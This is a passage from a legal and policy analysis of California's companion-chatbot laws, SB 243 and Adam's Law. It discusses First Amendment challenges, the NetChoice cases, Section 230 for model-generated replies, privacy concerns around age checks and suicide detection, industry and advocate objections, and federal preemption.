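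Users' rights are a better basis for protecting the output. The staff quoted a 2023 article by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson for the point that AI programs have no self to express. But the article leans toward protecting AI output, largely because people have a right to read it and to use it in their own speech. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, an advocate said that if the First Amendment doesn't protect the output at all, a government could require every chatbot to take its side on gender or marriage.

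That risk is serious enough that courts will probably protect most chatbot output, at least for adults. AEI expects that such protection would defeat most injury claims unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement.

A 2014 Minnesota case suggests which speech about suicide a state might be able to ban. William Melchert-Dinkel had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. The state's Supreme Court struck down the parts of a criminal law that banned "advising" and "encouraging" suicide but upheld the ban on "assisting", which can cover giving a particular person instructions.

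If a California court followed that reasoning, instructions would be easier to ban than encouragement. But the self-harm clause in Adam's Law names "encouraging" and doesn't mention instructing. The state could answer that Minnesota's law covered speech to adults, while California is protecting children.

No appeals court seems to have settled the matter in 2026. In April a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI, but the ruling concerned whether the case could run alongside a similar one in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported. Legal experts told Daily Journal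 in 2025 that the Raines' case could depend on the same question.

### Rules on content and rules on design

California can avoid much of this dispute if its laws regulate how a product works rather than the content it produces. Conway drew that distinction, but Goldman considers it nonsensical because nobody can explain what is wrong with an app's design without discussing what the app does. He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois case in which the court rejected claims that Roblox had addicted its users. The court thought "addictive" was just another way of saying "engaging".

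Goldman is right about some rules but not all of them. A judge can assess whether an app checks ages, or stores everything a child has told it, without reading any messages. In her September 2025 testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) criticized one such design feature, a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". But a court has to read the chatbot's words to know whether it broke the ban on expressing romantic interest.

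That ban is probably the most vulnerable item on the list in Adam's Law. Affection isn't obscene, and the Supreme Court refused to let California create a new category of forbidden speech for children in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about the state's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California argued that games are more dangerous because they are interactive, and Justice Antonin Scalia replied that choose-your-own-adventure books were interactive too.

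The state has a better argument this time because a companion chatbot, unlike a game scripted for everyone, writes to one child and can use what she said last week to keep her talking. Assembly staff argued that the bill covered only "abhorrent content" that would likely get an adult into legal trouble for saying it to a child. But they wrote that before legislators added the romance clause, and an adult who tells a 17-year-old that he loves her hasn't necessarily broken any law.

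### What the NetChoice cases imply

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, regularly challenges state laws about children online. Several of its cases are called *NetChoice v. Bonta*, because the attorney general defends California's laws in court. These cases are about websites and social media, but they show what a challenge to Adam's Law would look like.

The most worrying precedent for the state concerns the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which required companies to write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject and to act as censors for the state. Adam's Law also requires a written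 risk assessment, including for severe emotional harm. The state can argue that under Adam's Law a company assesses its own product's behavior rather than other people's posts, which seems a significant difference.

NetChoice sued over SB 976, the law on addictive feeds, in November 2024, as Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again* (2024) reported. Bonta did better in that case. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of the law standing and blocked only a default setting that hid "like" counts from children. It declined to rule on the age assurance requirement because that part would not take effect until January 1, 2027, so NetChoice or one of its members can soon challenge it again. Adam's Law uses the same age assurance standard for people who open a chatbot in a web browser, so a ruling against SB 976 could damage both laws.

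NetChoice is also fighting mandatory warnings. In October 2026 it sued over AB 56, which requires mental health warnings on social media, according to *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026). Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* quotes NetChoice's claim that the law forces companies to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. SB 243's notices are milder. One states the fact that the chatbot is an AI, and the other says only that companion chatbots "may not be suitable" for some minors.

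A state can also be sued over a rule presented as one about design. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) describes NetChoice's challenge to an Arkansas law against algorithms and design features that could "cause" a user to commit suicide.

The table gives a rough prediction of how the main rules in California's chatbot laws would fare.

| Rule | Type of rule | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|
| No obscene matter with a child | Content, but unprotected | Low |
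| No expressing romantic interest in a child | Content | High |
| No encouraging self-harm | Content | Moderate, because the state's interest is so strong |
| Default limits on time and memory | Mostly design | Moderate, because they also limit access to lawful speech |
| Written risk assessment | Compelled speech | Moderate |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Compelled speech, but factual | Low |

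Nobody seems to have challenged SB 243 or Adam's Law in court as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the industry accepts them, because most duties in Adam's Law start in July 2027 and a company that wanted to block them could reasonably wait until spring 2027.

### Section 230 and text that a company's own model writes

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger sends a child a sexual message on Instagram, the stranger is responsible for it and Meta generally isn't. In *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), a judge in California's social media cases described Section 230 as protection from liability for "speaking or publishing third-party content".

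Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content, and the company's own model, not a third party, writes a chatbot's replies. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, though OpenAI has raised it in the Raines' lawsuit.

A company could argue that the user's prompt produced the reply, or that the model only rearranges text that other people wrote. Character.AI would have a slightly stronger argument because its users create many of the characters. If a 14-year-old chats with a seductive character that another user designed, the character's description comes from a third party. But the model still generates the messages the child receives, so the argument probably fails for those.

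A court in Munich reached a similar conclusion about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *Liability stories*. German law differs from American law, but the distinction between linking to a statement and writing one would be much the same in California.

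The two main defenses are also hard to use together, because a company that calls the chatbot's words its own protected expression will have trouble arguing that they came from somebody else. Goldman suspects this is why the defendants in Garcia's case emphasized their users' rights and avoided saying whether they were publishers.

Section 230 now protects even social media companies less than it used to. On February 18, 2026, the day after Bonta's interview, a judge tentatively refused to dismiss California's case against TikTok under Section 230, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). In August the Ninth Circuit held that the law is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* criticized that decision, arguing that the law's great benefit was ending bad cases early, before they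 became expensive.

Meta still relies on Section 230 to challenge a verdict that a young woman won against it and Google. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that she was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms. A chatbot company can't easily make that argument because its own product generates half of the conversation.

### Privacy and access to information

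A company has to detect that a user is suicidal before it can respond. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that SB 243 may therefore lead operators to analyze conversations, make guesses about people's mental health and keep the records, which could conflict with users' wishes and with privacy law. SB 243 calls for "evidence-based methods" of detecting suicidal thoughts without specifying which methods qualify, so a cautious company may collect more data than it needs.

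The danger is real. Giella reported that the user records for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy were linked to risk scores the company had assigned. The best reply is that an operator can detect a crisis without keeping a file on it, by screening a message as it arrives, showing the crisis line and deleting the result. SB 243 bars companies from including personal information in their annual reports to the state, but it would protect users better if it also limited how long companies could keep what they infer.

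Age checks affect adults too. Under Adam's Law, an adult whose device sends no age signal may have to show an ID, let a company scan her face or accept a version of the chatbot made for children. The data companies collect for these checks can leak. Discord said in October 2025 that a breach at a contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, collected for appeals about age. Some adults will also stop asking a chatbot about abuse or their sexuality if they think they can be identified.

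Goldman wrote in 2025 that, until courts said otherwise, the First Amendment categorically prohibited mandatory age checks online. Weeks later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify ages, reasoning that the law burdened adults only incidentally.

That decision helps California more with apps that sell erotic role-play than with ChatGPT, because the Texas law applies only to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Most of what ChatGPT writes is lawful for a 12-year-old to read. California's main advantage is that its age signal reveals only an age bracket, which is far less intrusive than an ID check.

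One worry is that strict filters will cut teenagers off from help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned in 2026 that AB 1709, a California bill on social media, would deny young people "essential information and experiences", as Lecher reported. That bill is separate from Adam's Law, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss sex or suicide could have the same effect.

Adam's Law partly addresses this problem with an exception for information about abuse and other unsafe circumstances. If a child asks what to do about an uncle who touches her, the chatbot can give a helpful answer without putting its operator at legal risk. The exception doesn't mention sexual orientation. A gay 16-year-old with hostile parents may well be in unsafe circumstances, but an automatic filter won't detect that from a question about dating.

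The state can correctly reply that nothing in the law bans sex education and that companies choose to block it. But a company that expects penalties only for saying too much will predictably block more than the law requires. Bonta could reduce the problem without new legislation by publishing guidance that ordinary sex education and suicide prevention information are lawful. He could model it on the legal advisories on AI he issued in January 2025.

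### Too heavy or too weak

Trade groups that opposed Adam's Law in the summer of 2026 objected to both its drafting and its overall approach. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said the standard of "severe and reasonably foreseeable" emotional harm to a reasonable child was nearly impossible to apply, because children differ so much in development and resilience. It also considered the definition of excessive flattery too subjective and objected that public prosecutors could seek punitive damages without proving that anyone was harmed.

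TechNet, another trade group, argued that legislators were adding a second law before anyone knew whether the first, SB 243, worked. SB 243 had been in force for six months, and its first annual reports weren't due until July 2027. TechNet also thought the time limits made little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that annual risk assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small companies.

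TechNet's point about evidence is fair, but waiting is also risky when the alleged harm is a child's death. Its point about schoolwork is harder to answer, because a two-hour limit suits a romantic character better than a homework tool. The risk assessment could have let each operator set limits to match its product.

Several child advocates wanted the bill to go further. CFT proposed a ban on simulated friendship. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to stop companies from training models on children's conversations and from using unpredictable rewards to keep children engaged. Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to cover adults as well. Children Now supported the bill but asked for stronger terms. It had earlier criticized the abandoned ballot measure for "numerous loopholes".

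The companies did better on enforcement, since legislators dropped punitive damages and softened the audit rules in the final text. The advocates gained the romance clause but lost a requirement in the June draft that an operator notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of serious harm to the child. The enacted text lets operators respond to a threat of self-harm by connecting the child to a crisis line instead of alerting parents, although Lecher reported that they must alert parents.

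Both sides' complaints can be true, because the law can burden a careful startup with paperwork and still fail to cover a reckless company that claims its app admits only adults.

### Whether Congress should decide

Congress can override state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Supporters of a single national rule argue that a chatbot works the same way in every state and companies shouldn't need fifty versions of it. State rules can differ even on a simple notice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's survey of 2025 laws. New York requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI at the start of a conversation and every three hours. Utah requires the disclosure before access or when the user asks. Maine doesn't specify how often, and SB 243 requires the three-hour reminder only for known minors.

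A company could satisfy all four states by following the strictest rule, so this patchwork is annoying but manageable. The objection to it would be stronger if one state required what another prohibited. The objection is also about democracy, because California legislators may in practice set the rules for children in Ohio, where voters can't remove them.

Bonta wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. He made that case on February 10, 2026, a week before he spoke to Reuters, when he and 39 other attorneys general wrote to Congress about the Kids Online Safety Act. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta* (2026) compares two versions of the bill:

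| | Senate version, S. 1748 | House version, H.R. 6484 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | A duty of care to prevent and reduce harms to minors | "Reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" for a limited list of harms |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Congress would override them |

The Senate version includes sexual exploitation and suicide among its harms, but it was written mainly for social media, so its effect on chatbots is uncertain. The attorneys general of Republican states such as Utah and South Carolina also signed the letter, so support for it extends beyond California and Democrats. Bonta repeated his support on November 4 with a bipartisan coalition of 45 attorneys general (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online*, 2026).

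A good deal of history supports Bonta's argument that Congress moves too slowly, but that argument only justifies letting states act until Congress does. To justify keeping stricter state rules afterward, he needs his other argument, that states can respond faster when a new danger appears, and chatbots are a good example of one.

The White House generally opposes state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also asked his advisers for a bill that would override such laws but leave lawful child safety protections in place.

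An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Adam's Law would easily fit the child-safety exception, but SB 243's suicide rule might not, because it also protects adults. The exception limited only the proposed bill, not the task force's lawsuits.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and lawmakers have tried narrower approaches since. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft bill. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

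Most of Adam's Law regulates how companies offer a finished product to children, which isn't obviously "development". A company could still argue that testing a model for risks before release, which the law requires, is part of development. A Senate draft from September seems broader. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

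A federal law could also be stricter than California's. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors altogether, and that is roughly what Newsom feared AB 1064 would do.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3 will expire. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks a federal standard has become possible.
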